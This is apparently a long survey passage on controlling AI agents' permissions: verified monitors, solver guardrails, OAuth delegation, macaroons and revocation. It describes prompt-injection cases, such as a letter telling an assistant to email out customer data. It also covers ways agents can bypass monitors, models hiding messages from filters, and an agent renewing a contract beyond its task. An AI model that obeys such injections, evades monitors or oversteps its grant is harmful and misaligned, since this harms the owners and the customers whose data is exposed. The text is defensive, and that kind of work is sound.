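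A model can write a policy for a request nobody anticipated, but it may mistranslate the request. The policy for Alice's urgent emails contains several examples. She wanted replies to urgent messages, but the rule requires the word "urgent" in the subject, so it would block a reply headed "Server down". The rule's explanation limits recipients to a list of known colleagues, but its pattern accepts any address at the company. Patterns can also match more than they appear to. A pattern that matches "@work.com" anywhere in an address, rather than only at the end, would accept `eve@work.com.example.net`.

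Someone who reads only the explanation would miss these differences. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to check that explanations match the rules. Even an accurate translation cannot make a vague request precise, and Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request produces a broad policy that may permit harmful calls.

Users could correct such mistakes, but the evidence suggests they often won't. Tsai and Bagdasarian cite research showing that smartphone users grant apps excessive permissions because they want to use the apps. Many Claude Code users likewise wrote rules that allowed almost any command. Users may pay more attention to Progent's requests because they are infrequent, but each approval covers more, as with Prudentia's endorsements. When the manager raises the refund limit on order 1043, she permits every later refund that fits the new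 rule.

Some systems try to learn what users would choose. Zhou and Zhang describe work that predicts people's data-sharing choices from context, and a system called Janus that applies a user's standing rules before a permission assistant considers the remaining calls. Prediction can reduce interruptions, especially for routine choices. However, predicting that the manager would approve a large payment is a poor substitute for asking her, because a mistaken payment would do far more harm than an interruption.

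### Choosing a plan within the grant

The permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent chooses to do it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, which it can either process locally or copy to a hosted service. Permission to read the records does not include permission to disclose them to another company, so an assistant with only read permission should process them locally, even if the hosted service is faster.

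Least privilege therefore applies before the agent makes its first call. If R(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires and G is the set the agent has been granted, the agent should choose a plan for which R(π) ⊆ G. If several plans qualify, it can prefer the one that exposes the least data or does the least damage if something goes wrong. Restricting an agent to the permissions its plan requires is not enough, because a plan that uses the hosted service requires disclosure, so the restriction would allow it.

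Zhou and Zhang distinguish systems that select permissions to cover a proposed plan, such as MiniScope, from systems that use the policy to guide the choice of plan, such as Prudentia. If every plan needs more than the grant allows, the agent can request approval before it starts, so that a failed call doesn't leave work half finished. The agent may misjudge what a plan needs, so the monitor must still check each call. A planning mistake then leads to a blocked call, provided the policy correctly expresses the grant.

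### Default deny in practice

Companies can check tool calls without a research prototype. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on September 2026 guidance from specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. According to the guidance, denying tool calls by default is the most critical architectural pattern for agent security. It recommends running these checks at scale with Cedar, a language for authorisation rules, or Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine. Under the guidance, high-impact actions always go to a person, while low-impact actions can run unattended if the model's confidence is high.

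Shi and colleagues argue that existing policy languages, including Cedar, do not suit the changing needs of agents. The two positions are compatible if a company uses such a language for rules that apply to every task, such as the £50 cap, and a more adaptable system for each task's permissions. The fixed rules also work from the first day, whereas the guidance recommends collecting at least 30 days of data about an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the rules that detect unusual activity.

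The guidance also advises against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders in one component. The retailer's assistant has all three, since it reads customers' letters and answers them. The retailer could have one component read the letters and another send replies from a fixed set of templates, but customers with unusual problems would then have to wait for a clerk.

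These checks apply only to calls that pass through them. For example, Progent can run as a proxy that intercepts calls to external tools, but in that mode it cannot control tools built into the agent. The retailer's assistant could likewise bypass the refund tool if it had the payment provider's password. To prevent this, the retailer could replace the password with a credential that carries its own limits.

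## Proving that an action is allowed: verified monitors, solvers and checked programs

Progent and Conseca apply their rules with ordinary code, and neither comes with a proof that the code applies them correctly. Such a proof could cover the monitor's code once, before anyone uses it. A verifier could instead check each action just before it runs, or check a whole program that the agent writes for its task. Researchers proposed a system of each kind in 2026. In all three, somebody has to write down what the agent may do, and the proof covers only what they wrote.

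### seL4, a verified kernel

The best-known precedent is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and passes messages between programs). It uses capabilities in Hardy's sense, so a program can reach only the resources it holds a token for. In 2009, a team led by Gerwin Klein at NICTA, an Australian research institute, proved that the kernel's C code always follows its specification. Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proof.

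The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, far fewer than the operating system Anderson had considered too large to analyse. Even so, the proof took about 20 person-years, compared with about two for designing and writing the kernel. Nearly half the proof effort went into methods and tools that later projects could reuse.

The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. Later work removed the compiler from this list for some processors, and proved that a correctly configured kernel stops programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. That proof does not cover leaks through timing. The owner must still configure the kernel correctly. If the retailer gave its assistant capabilities for both the customer mailbox and the outside network, seL4 would let it send the letters out.

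### Agenra and permissions that run out

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a partly verified monitor for agents' tool calls. Its policy language covers permissions that depend on earlier events. In their main example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. The policy has four requirements:

- The message may contain only public data. The report is confidential, and a trusted tool called Sanitize produces a public version by selecting approved fields.
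- The body of the message must come from Sanitize.
- The recipient must match the address that a named directory lookup returned for Alice.
- The agent gets one attempt to send, and both the user's permissions and the application's own limits must allow it.

The agent refers to stored values by handles, and the monitor looks up each value and its origin, so the agent cannot claim to send the public version while sending the original. The monitor deducts the permission before the mail tool runs. A failed attempt still counts, because the message may have gone out despite the error. If a later lookup returns a different address for Alice, the monitor blocks further messages to her for the rest of the task.

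When permissions have limited uses, widening one can block a sequence of actions that the policy previously allowed. Suppose a policy lists one deletion of file B, then one deletion of file A. The agent can delete A and then B. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. The monitor counts each call against the first permission that fits, so deleting A uses up the widened permission and leaves none for B. The agent could also delete A twice, if somebody restored it in between. Progent's solver compares which calls two policies allow, so it would detect that the permission was widened but not that the agent can no longer delete A and then B.

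Shivakumar and colleagues used Lean to prove properties of the monitor, including these:

| Proved property | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Every call the monitor admits fits both permission lists, and no permission exceeds its quota | Calls run one at a time, and tools have only their declared effects |
| An argument comes from the tool that the policy requires | The system records all the data each tool used |
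| An approval for one exact call works only once | Only a trusted reviewer can issue approvals |
| Under supported policies, confidential data reaches an outside message only through a trusted release step | Sources have correct labels, and Sanitize really removes the secrets |
| Certain policy changes preserve every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed | Tools return the same results under both policies |

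The monitor runs compiled Lean code, and many of the proofs concern the functions that make its decisions. The proofs do not cover the Lean compiler or the Python code that translates the policy, passes calls to Lean and then runs the tools. If Python runs a different call from the one Lean checked, the guarantee fails. Python also separates the agent from the monitor's controls, but an agent that can run arbitrary Python code in the same process can bypass this separation. A coding agent would therefore need to run in a separate sandbox to meet Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor.

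The verified monitor adds little delay. Tasks of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 for a Python version. Checking a policy change took about a tenth of a second. Agenra can also search for forbidden sequences of calls, using the same Lean functions as the monitor, but the search becomes slow as tasks get longer. For the report task, searching sequences of up to six events took 0.8 seconds, while searching up to eight took 154 seconds. A second search tool uses the SMT solver Z3, but Lean has verified only part of the argument that the tool's formulas match the monitor.

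To test the checks on policy changes, the researchers wrote 51 changes, of which 21 preserved every existing task and 30 broke at least one. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the 30. It also certified a real change in which the developers of Dyad, an open-source app builder, raised a message quota from five to ten. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the quota for sending the report from one to two preserves every existing task, but it lets the agent send a second message.

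The tests with agents are weaker evidence for the value of verification. Under fixed attacks, an agent running on Qwen sent the private report in 15 of 20 runs without a monitor, and one running on Hermes did so in 1 of 20. Agenra stopped all of these disclosures, but so did a simple guard the researchers wrote by hand for the task. The attacks also cut task completion to 5 of 20 for Qwen and 10 of 20 for Hermes, with or without protection. In separate tests on GitHub tasks, no attack on the Claude models succeeded, even without a guard. The proofs do add assurance about sequences of calls that nobody tested.

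### A solver for each action

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to check each proposed action. The agent must express the action as a short structured record, such as a transfer of 300, which fixed code translates into a logical formula. The agent may attach its own proof, but the system does not rely on it and uses the action's actual values instead.

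Z3 then considers the current state, the action and a set of invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. If they contradict each other, the action does not run. In the main example, the state consists of the total sent so far, o, the daily limit, ℓ, and the agent's privilege level, p. They start at 0, 500 and 1, and there are two invariants:

o ≤ ℓ  
If ℓ ≠ 500, then p ≥ 10

Suppose the agent sends 350 and then proposes another 300. Each transfer is below the limit, but the total would be 650, and the solver finds that 650 ≤ 500 is false. Raising the limit to 700 would violate the second invariant, because the agent's privilege is only 1. These two invariants would not stop the agent from raising its own privilege to 10 first, so the benchmark has a separate rule against that.

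Wu and colleagues argue by induction that every reachable state is safe. Let s_k be the state after k steps, j the formula for action j, and Φ the invariants.

1. The starting state s₀ satisfies Φ, because its designers checked it.
2. Suppose s_k satisfies Φ and the agent proposes j. The solver checks whether s_k, j and Φ can all be true together.
3. If they cannot, the action does not run. The state stays the same, so it is still safe.
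4. If they can, the action runs. The proof assumes that the action does exactly what its formula describes, and concludes that the next state, s_{k+1}, satisfies Φ.
5. The same argument applies to every later step, so every reachable state is safe.

The fourth step has a gap even if the formula is accurate, because satisfiability shows only that at least one solution exists, and the real outcome may be a different one. Suppose the retailer's assistant proposes a payment of €600 with a limit of £500, and the formula requires only that the exchange rate be positive. The solver can satisfy the formula with a rate of £0.80 to the euro, which makes the payment £480. If the bank then applies a rate of £0.86, the payment is £516 and breaks the limit.

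A sound check would ask the solver to find an outcome that breaks the rules:

s_k ∧ j ∧ ¬Φ

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and Φ applies to the state after the action. The action should run only if this formula has no solution. In the exchange-rate example, £0.86 is a solution, so the monitor would block the payment. Both checks give the same answer when the formula completely determines the next state, as in the transfer example. The induction therefore works for that example but not for every action the system could describe.

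Even the stronger check works only if the formula describes everything relevant about the action. If a refund tool also emails the customer's order history to a delivery company, a formula that covers only the amount will miss the disclosure. Wu and colleagues limit this risk by keeping the set of actions small enough for people to inspect every translation by hand. An appendix gives another proof of safety, but it defines possible transitions as those that satisfy the rules, so the conclusion is true almost by definition. The proof does not establish whether the real tools behave that way.

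The researchers tested the system on 90 tasks, divided equally among split payments, attempts to change the rules, and legitimate payments. One of the six models produced no valid runs. With the other five, the solver made no errors, while a language model used as a judge was right between 43 and 100 per cent of the time. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, excluding the other steps, and the judge took about 15 seconds. However, the only conventional check they tested did not take earlier payments into account, and an ordinary program that kept a running total would also have stopped the split payments. The 30 legitimate tasks are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of almost 10 per cent, and the researchers describe the experiments as illustrations.

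The paper presents its approach as protection against superhuman AI and draws on Gödel's and Turing's theorems about the limits of logic and computation. The system it tests uses much simpler contradictions, such as the one between 650 and 500. These can stop even a very capable agent, provided it cannot tamper with the monitor or find a harmful action that the rules omit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions seriously limit the method, which they consider better suited to "enumerable, non-negotiable rights" than to broad commercial constraints.

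### Checking a program before it runs

Checking one action at a time can leave a task half finished when a later action fails. If the agent writes a program for the whole task, a verifier can check it before any of it runs, as CaMeLoT does for some rules about the order of steps. A more general version is outlined in the paper that compares Progent and Conseca as security games. In that paper, an AIOracle is any AI system that learns from data and then answers requests. A "creative" AIOracle writes the program, and a "boring" one checks it against a constitution, meaning a written set of requirements for avoiding harm.

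The program needs enough structure and explanation for the checker to analyse it. Suppose the retailer's constitution limits the refunds in one run to £1,000, and the assistant writes:

```
total = 0
for claim in approved_claims:
    # total is the sum refunded so far, and total <= 1000
    if total + claim.amount <= 1000:
        refund(claim.order, claim.amount)
        total = total + claim.amount
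```

The comment states a loop invariant, a condition that holds each time the loop starts. The verifier can check that the invariant is true at the beginning, when the total is zero, and that each pass through the loop keeps it true. This proves that the limit holds for any number of claims, if the refund tool pays exactly the amount requested. Without the comment, the verifier would have to find the invariant itself, and no method can do this for every program.

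The system is useful only if the AI that writes the program cooperates, but verification does not depend on trusting the AI. If the comment is false, the proof fails and the program does not run. This is the idea behind proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1997 for running programs from untrusted suppliers. The host checks a proof that comes with the program, which is usually much easier than finding one.

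Requiring this structure also addresses a problem with checking unrestricted output. An earlier theoretical result shows that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a malicious model can hide harmful messages that a filter with limited computing power cannot detect. A verifier that rejects any program it cannot prove safe does not need to recognise every harmful one, but it will also reject safe programs that lack a usable proof.

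The researchers proved that a combined system's chance of failing is at most the sum of its parts' chances, and their theorem also covers this pair. But the theorem allows the checker to be another fallible AI system, so it does not show that any particular program is safe. The researchers did not build the proof-based checker or measure how often an AI can write programs the checker would accept.

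Even a working verifier could not check whether an answer is useful or satisfying to the user, because no program can compute this. If a user asks which meeting is next and the assistant replies that it is the one after her current meeting, the answer is correct but useless. A verifier could still prove that the assistant read only her calendar and sent nothing to anyone else.

### Four properties of a secure action

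A proof must establish a specific property, and a limit on payments covers only a small part of what an owner cares about. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes four properties that depend on an action's context. It defines them using oracle functions, which are hypothetical functions that always return the right answer, even if no one knows how to compute it.

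| Property | What it requires | What the oracle functions must determine |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The user's goal is permitted, and the work so far serves it | The goal of the request, and whether earlier steps serve it |
| Action alignment | The next action serves the goal | Whether this action contributes to it |
| Source authorisation | The instructions behind the action come from an authenticated source | Which inputs acted as instructions, and who supplied them |
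| Data isolation | Data goes only to recipients allowed to receive it | Where the data came from |

Suppose the retailer's manager asks her assistant to summarise the day's letters. One letter contains an instruction to email all customer data to an outside address, and the assistant sends the email. The instruction came from a stranger, so the action violates source authorisation. Sending the data does not help summarise the letters, so it also violates action alignment. Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as a violation of both. The outsider has no permission to receive the data, so the action also violates data isolation. Task alignment may still hold at that moment, because it considers only the steps before the email.

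Both conditions matter because outside instructions are often harmless. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the recipe may include an instruction to set the oven to 350°F. The website is not an authenticated source, but the instruction serves the user's goal. A filter that removed every outside instruction would make the recipe useless.

The framework's combined formula has a logical problem, however. Let H_a = 1 mean that the action serves the user's goal. The formula requires H_a = 1 for action alignment, and then states the source condition as:

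the source is authenticated, or H_a = 1

Any action that satisfies the first requirement automatically satisfies the source condition, so the source condition never changes the formula's result. This conflicts with an example in the same paper, in which a user asks an agent to buy ingredients and a recipe website tells it which of her payment cards to use. Siu and colleagues treat this as a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though the payment serves her goal. Their formula would allow it. To exclude it, the formula would have to distinguish what a source may influence from what it may authorise, as Zhou and Zhang do. The website could then influence the choice of ingredients but not the choice of card.

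### Why the oracle functions need approximations

Nobody can yet reliably determine which parts of a language model's input it treated as instructions. Methods based on the model's attention, or on estimates of how much each input influenced the output, give only a rough answer. There may not even be a yes-or-no answer for each part, because a customer's letter, for example, can influence a decision without determining it.

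Tracing where data came from is easier outside the language model. Agenra can prove that a message body came from Sanitize because the monitor records which tool produced each stored value. When a language model combines several texts, the monitor has to use FIDES's cautious approximation and treat all of them as influences on the output.

Whether an action serves a user's goal is a judgement about meaning. A language model can estimate this, but its answers may vary and an attacker may manipulate them. Siu and colleagues cite AgentDojo results in which a prompt injection detector reduced successful attacks by 86 per cent, but also lowered task completion from 69.0 to 41.5 per cent when there was no attack. They treat the detector as an approximation of action alignment and attribute the drop in task completion to its imprecision.

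As with Progent and Conseca, judging actions individually can miss harmful combinations. For example, an agent might copy a sensitive file into a project folder and later give every user of the computer access to that folder's contents. Each step could serve a legitimate task, but together they expose the file. Siu and colleagues based their four properties on attacks described in 87 papers and do not claim that the properties cover every violation.

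### What the user meant

An owner can write a more precise rule instead of asking a model to judge her goal, but the rule may leave out part of what she meant. With Agenra, for example, the original policy for Alice's report required the message to contain only public data, but did not require the body to come from Sanitize. An agent could therefore send Alice unrelated public text and use up the only permitted message. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls recorded during their tests, this policy admitted five with a body from the wrong source, while their handwritten guard admitted none of them.

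The monitor had enforced the original policy correctly, so a better proof of its code would not have revealed the mistake. The researchers added the missing rule, which rejected all five calls. But the agent could still pass an attacker's text through Sanitize and send the result, because the new rule checked only which tool had produced the body. The researchers showed that also requiring Sanitize's input to come from the private report would stop this and still allow all six legitimate ways of completing the task.

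Comparing the policy with a separately written guard exposed an omission that the proofs could not detect. An owner can make a similar comparison by having two people write the rules independently, then investigating any calls that one set allows and the other blocks. A search tool like Agenra's can also show the owner examples of what a policy permits. The retailer's manager may not think to write a rule about where a message body comes from, but she would probably notice an example in which her assistant sends Alice the wrong text.

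## Delegated credentials: passing a user's authority to an agent

Many of an agent's actions take effect at services run by other companies, where the owner cannot install her own monitor. The retailer's payment provider, for example, receives only a request and a credential. If the credential is the manager's password, the provider cannot tell whether she or her assistant made the request, and it will carry out any request she is authorized to make. A delegated credential identifies both of them and can limit the assistant to part of the manager's authority.

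### Three tokens for one delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using three tokens, which are signed records that a service can verify.

- The user's ID token identifies the manager. Websites already use such tokens when people sign in through an identity provider.
- The agent's ID token identifies the assistant and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
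- The delegation token authorises the assistant to act for the manager. She signs it, and it specifies what the assistant may do and when the permission expires.

The delegation token refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each. A service can therefore detect an attempt to use the delegation token with a different user or agent.

South and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys a flight. The user could paste her card number into the conversation and tell the agent to stay within a budget, but whether it did so would depend on the model's behaviour. With a delegated credential, the booking service can hold the card details and enforce the budget itself. In another example, an agent that handles only text logs in to a telemedicine site as a doctor. The site offers a patient's video assessment, which the agent cannot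 process, and the doctor overlooks the agent's note that it did not use all the information. If the agent's ID token had described this limitation, the site could have asked a person to review the video.

South and colleagues say the enforced limits should name resources, such as folders and databases, because ordinary software can check these more reliably than a task such as "draft a financial report". A language model could write the limits from the user's instructions, as in Progent and Conseca, but South and colleagues left testing this to future work.

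### One refund through the existing standards

The proposal extends OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one service limited access to another. For example, it lets a calendar application read a traveller's airline bookings without learning her password. She approves the access at an authorisation server, which issues an access token that the application presents with each request.

Suppose the retailer's assistant has to refund £30 on order 1043. In simplified form, its token could contain:

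```
sub:  manager
act:  refund assistant
aud:  payment provider's tool server
exp:  15:10 today
authorization_details:  refund, order 1043, £30
```

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a token can record both the manager and the assistant. The assistant sends the authorisation server one token representing the manager and another representing itself, and receives a new token with her identity in `sub` and its own in `act`. The standard calls this delegation. It also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the manager and the provider cannot tell that an agent is involved. If the assistant passes the job to a second agent, the next token can list both agents. However, the provider must base its decision only on the user and the current agent, so the earlier entries can help an investigator but do not restrict access.

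OAuth tokens traditionally carry scopes, which are broad permissions such as "read profile". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) adds the `authorization_details` field because a scope is too coarse to express a request such as transferring €45 to a particular merchant. The authorisation server can show the manager the order and the amount before she consents, and the provider can then enforce both.

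Each service defines its own subfields, which makes the field harder to use safely. One service may treat permission to write as including permission to read, while another keeps them separate. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore provide no standard way to determine whether one request covers more access than another. Progent's solver makes this comparison for its policies. An agent can also easily request too much. An entry that lists "read" and "write" together with "contacts" and "photos" covers all four combinations, so an agent that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries.

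The `aud` field names the service that should accept the token. The Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI models to tools, relies on this field. Under the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a tool server must reject tokens issued for other servers and must not pass tokens on. Otherwise, it could become a confused deputy by using the manager's token at a service she never meant it to reach. According to separate security guidance from Model Context Protocol (2026), this protection depends on whether the authorisation server supports binding tokens to their destination.

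The protocol makes authorisation optional, and its rules don't apply to tool servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate with the agent directly. Those servers take their credentials from the local environment. Permissions can also build up during a session. When a request needs permissions that the token lacks, the server lists them, and the agent's software requests a new token that covers them and everything it requested before. This avoids repeated interruptions, but an agent that needed to delete one file may still be able to delete others later in the session.

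### Narrowing a credential with a macaroon

An agent often passes part of its job to a sub-agent, which should receive no more authority than that part requires. Passing on a credential with its permissions narrowed, and never widened, is called attenuation. With token exchange, the agent has to ask the authorisation server for a narrower token each time, but it can narrow a macaroon by itself. Macaroons are a type of credential that Arnar Birgisson and colleagues at Google introduced in 2014.

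The payment provider creates the macaroon with a secret key K and a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can calculate the code without the key, and the code does not reveal the key. Each new condition uses the previous code as its key:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)  
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order = 1043")  
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ £30")  
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "before 15:10")

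Suppose the provider gives the assistant the identifier, the conditions on the order and amount, and the code s₂. Before passing the macaroon to a sub-agent, the assistant adds the time limit and calculates s₃. The sub-agent receives the identifier, the three conditions and s₃, but not s₂. When it requests the refund, the provider recalculates the chain from K, compares the result with s₃, and checks that every condition is true.

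The sub-agent cannot delete the time limit, because the shorter list would need to be paired with s₂, which the sub-agent cannot compute from s₃. It can add "amount ≤ £500", but the £30 condition still applies. As with Progent's automatic policy updates, the sub-agent can therefore only narrow the permission, even if an injection has taken it over.

This guarantee assumes that K stays secret, that the provider rejects any macaroon with a condition it does not recognize, and that the sub-agent cannot find s₂ elsewhere, such as in a conversation it shares with the assistant. A stolen macaroon works for the thief unless one of its conditions ties it to its intended holder.

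Attenuation also cannot correct a grant that was too broad. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects permissions by comparing their meaning with the task and then narrows them with macaroons. If the selection gives the first agent unneeded access to payroll, a sub-agent could still receive that access. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the OpenID Connect sign-in standard, would require every delegation to stay within the delegator's permissions.

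### A valid credential for a forbidden act

A limit can also disappear when software turns a policy into a credential. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one approved summary to Alice, and the written policy records both the content and the recipient. But the system issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. If the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service checks the credential, correctly finds it valid and delivers the message.

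Every component has followed its own rules, so checking the components separately would not reveal the mistake. Zhou and Zhang therefore state a condition on the whole system:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives every effect that those controls allow, and α expresses those effects in the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. The condition requires the policy to permit every effect that the controls allow.

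| Effect allowed by the general mail credential | Permitted by the policy? |
|---|---|
| Send the summary to Alice | Yes |
| Send the summary to Bob | No |
| Send the full report to Alice | No |

The last two effects are in the left set but not the right one, so the system fails the condition before the agent has sent anything. The owner could fix this with a credential that names Alice and the summary, if the mail service can check those details. Otherwise, the owner could put a monitor in front of the mail service and give the credential only to the monitor.

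The condition covers only safety, so a system that blocked everything would satisfy it. Software can check it automatically if the policy and the tools' effects are expressed in a simple enough logic, the translation α captures every possible effect, and the agent has no way around the controls. Someone also has to keep the tool descriptions up to date, because the makers of a report tool, for example, could start sending data to an outside company for processing without changing the tool's name or arguments.

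A delegated credential can keep every restriction and still permit actions outside the purpose of the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that tries to renew an expiring subscription to document-signing software so that it can continue its work. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, which was not part of the task. OpenAI recommends requiring separate approval for new commitments, which works only if the payment system can distinguish a renewal from an ordinary invoice.

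### Two purchases from permission for one

Credentials that are each properly limited can still permit too much in combination. Suppose a user lets an agent buy one printer, and the agent asks two sub-agents to look for a good price, giving each permission to buy one. If both do, the user gets two printers even though neither sub-agent exceeded its limit. Macaroons would not prevent this, because each sub-agent's credential is no broader than the original.

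The owner can divide some limits in advance, for example by giving two sub-agents £500 each from a budget of £1,000. This needs no coordination, although one of them may run out while the other has money to spare. She cannot divide permission to buy one printer, so the sub-agents have to draw on a shared record. Before buying, each must reserve the purchase:

```
reserve(purchase):
    in one indivisible step:
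        if bought + reserved < limit:
            reserved = reserved + 1
            allow the purchase
        otherwise:
            refuse it
```

| Event | Bought | Reserved | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves one printer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sub-agent A reserves it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sub-agent B asks, and the system refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A's order succeeds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If A's order definitely fails, the system cancels the reservation and B can try. The system has to check and reserve in a single step, or both sub-agents could pass the check, as happened with the retailer's two £40 refunds.

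Repeated attempts by a single agent cause a similar problem. Many services let a buyer attach an identifier to an order, and if the same identifier arrives twice, they carry out the order only once. This works well for ordinary software, which repeats a failed request exactly. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a failure by changing its plan, such as by ordering from a different shop or splitting the order in two, and then the identifier no longer matches. A reservation still protects the user if the system keeps it until someone finds out what happened to the original order.

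### What revocation can stop

An owner may want to withdraw a permission because the agent has misbehaved or because she has changed her mind. The effect of withdrawing it depends on how far the agent's request has progressed.

| When the owner revokes | What she can prevent | What she cannot prevent by revoking |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent sends the request | The action, if the service checks for revocation or the credential has expired | Use of data the agent has already copied |
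| While the service is carrying it out | Further requests and retries | The action itself, unless the service can cancel it |
| After it has taken effect | Further requests | The effect. She may be able to return a printer but cannot recall a letter |

Suppose the agent orders the printer and the connection times out before a reply arrives. The order may never have reached the shop, or the shop may have accepted it and the reply may have been lost. The agent cannot tell which happened. Revoking its permission prevents another attempt but does not reveal whether the shop has already sold the printer. Only the shop's records can show that, so the system should ask the shop and count the printer as reserved until it gets an answer.

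Delegation makes revocation harder because one credential can be used to obtain others. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, exchanging a token creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the first does not necessarily cancel the second. Owners can limit the problem by using short-lived tokens, but even the 60-second token in the standard's example gives an agent time to make many requests.

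OpenAI advises companies to prepare to stop an agent and to revoke its authority as two separate operations. A stopped agent may leave behind a token that another service can still use, and an agent whose credentials have been revoked may continue with work that does not need them. In VERA, a system described by Zhou and Zhang, a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent authorisation remains valid. If both the manager and the accountant have authorised an agent to read the order records, it can still read them after the manager withdraws her permission. This protects the accountant's work, but the manager may wrongly believe that she has ended the agent's access.

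### Standards work in 2026

The main gap in the published standards is delegation through several agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent a delegated agent across different kinds of token. Another IETF draft proposes six ways to preserve a chain of agents through successive token exchanges. They differ in how much of the chain each service can see and in whether it can verify the chain cryptographically. A service that sees the whole chain can refuse requests that came through an agent it distrusts, but it also learns which other companies were involved.

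Detailed authorisation requests have no shared set of fields. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft, would let an agent's software look up the fields a service requires and standardise the reply when a request omits necessary details. This would help an agent ask for authorisation to make one refund on one order at a service it had not used before, although services could still define their fields differently.

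IETF drafts can change or lapse before they become standards. The April version of McGuinness's draft expired on 1 November. OpenAI's guide cites another draft, on agent authentication and authorisation, and notes that it is one group's work in progress and not an IETF standard.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, describes "on-behalf-of" flows in *AI Identity* (2026), in which the agent presents its own credential together with the user's token and receives a new token that identifies the user and the agent separately. Jones and colleagues had already standardised this token exchange. According to *AI Identity*, companies that apply ordinary OAuth to agents tend either to let the agent reuse the user's token or to give it a broad, permanent key, and both make it harder to establish who did what.

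The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April. NIST (2026) asked how organisations use agents, which standards they follow, and how they identify, authorise and audit the agents. It also asked about controls against prompt injection, which credentials do not prevent, although they can limit the damage. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST now offers a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis.

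### Credentials that last for one task

Two vendors have proposed ways of combining these parts. In OpenAI's guide, each request from an employee creates a task token. The token is tied to the employee and to the software that runs the agent, and it can record the task's purpose and limits. The agent's software exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each intended for one resource and action. The company can therefore refuse a permission before the agent receives any credential for it. The guide suggests that companies consider expanding an agent's capabilities as they gain evidence that its limits work. A company that does this relies partly on the track record of its controls, which it can build up by deliberately attacking them.

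*The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock) describes a more detailed design from Cloudflare, which sells network and security services. Before the agent starts a task, the system calculates a ceiling on its permissions. It takes the permissions that the user and the agent service both hold and that appear in the approved template for that kind of task, then applies the data owner's rules. The agent cannot exceed this ceiling during the task. If it needs more permissions, somebody has to authorise a new task.

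A standard called DPoP also ties the credential to a secret key held by the software around the agent, so a thief who copies only the credential cannot use it. DPoP's proof covers the address and type of a request but not its contents, so the same proof could accompany a refund of £30 or £3,000. Silverlock's design therefore fixes the complete request before checking it, then sends exactly that version.

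The most distinctive part is the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions once the agent has requested sensitive data. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers each night and posts a summary to the finance team. It can also open support cases with the processor. When the report arrives, the system withholds it from the agent until it has withdrawn the agent's access to the processor and its support desk and every control has confirmed the change. An instruction hidden in one of the ledgers tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case, but the agent can no longer reach the support desk. It cannot put the history in the summary either, because the summary has a fixed format for status and totals, with no free text.

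Like the labels in FIDES, this restricts what an agent may do after it has read something sensitive, but it applies to the whole task and nobody can lift it until the task ends. An agent that found a real discrepancy in the ledgers could not report it to the processor without a new task. Silverlock acknowledges that broad restrictions will block harmless work, and offers a worked example rather than test results. The design also depends on routing all the agent's traffic through the controls, a kind of service that Cloudflare sells.

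The model uses a track record to adjust the templates for future tasks. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system proposes removing it. If legitimate work keeps failing because the same permission is refused, the system can propose adding it. A person reviews each proposal, because an unused permission may be essential in a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

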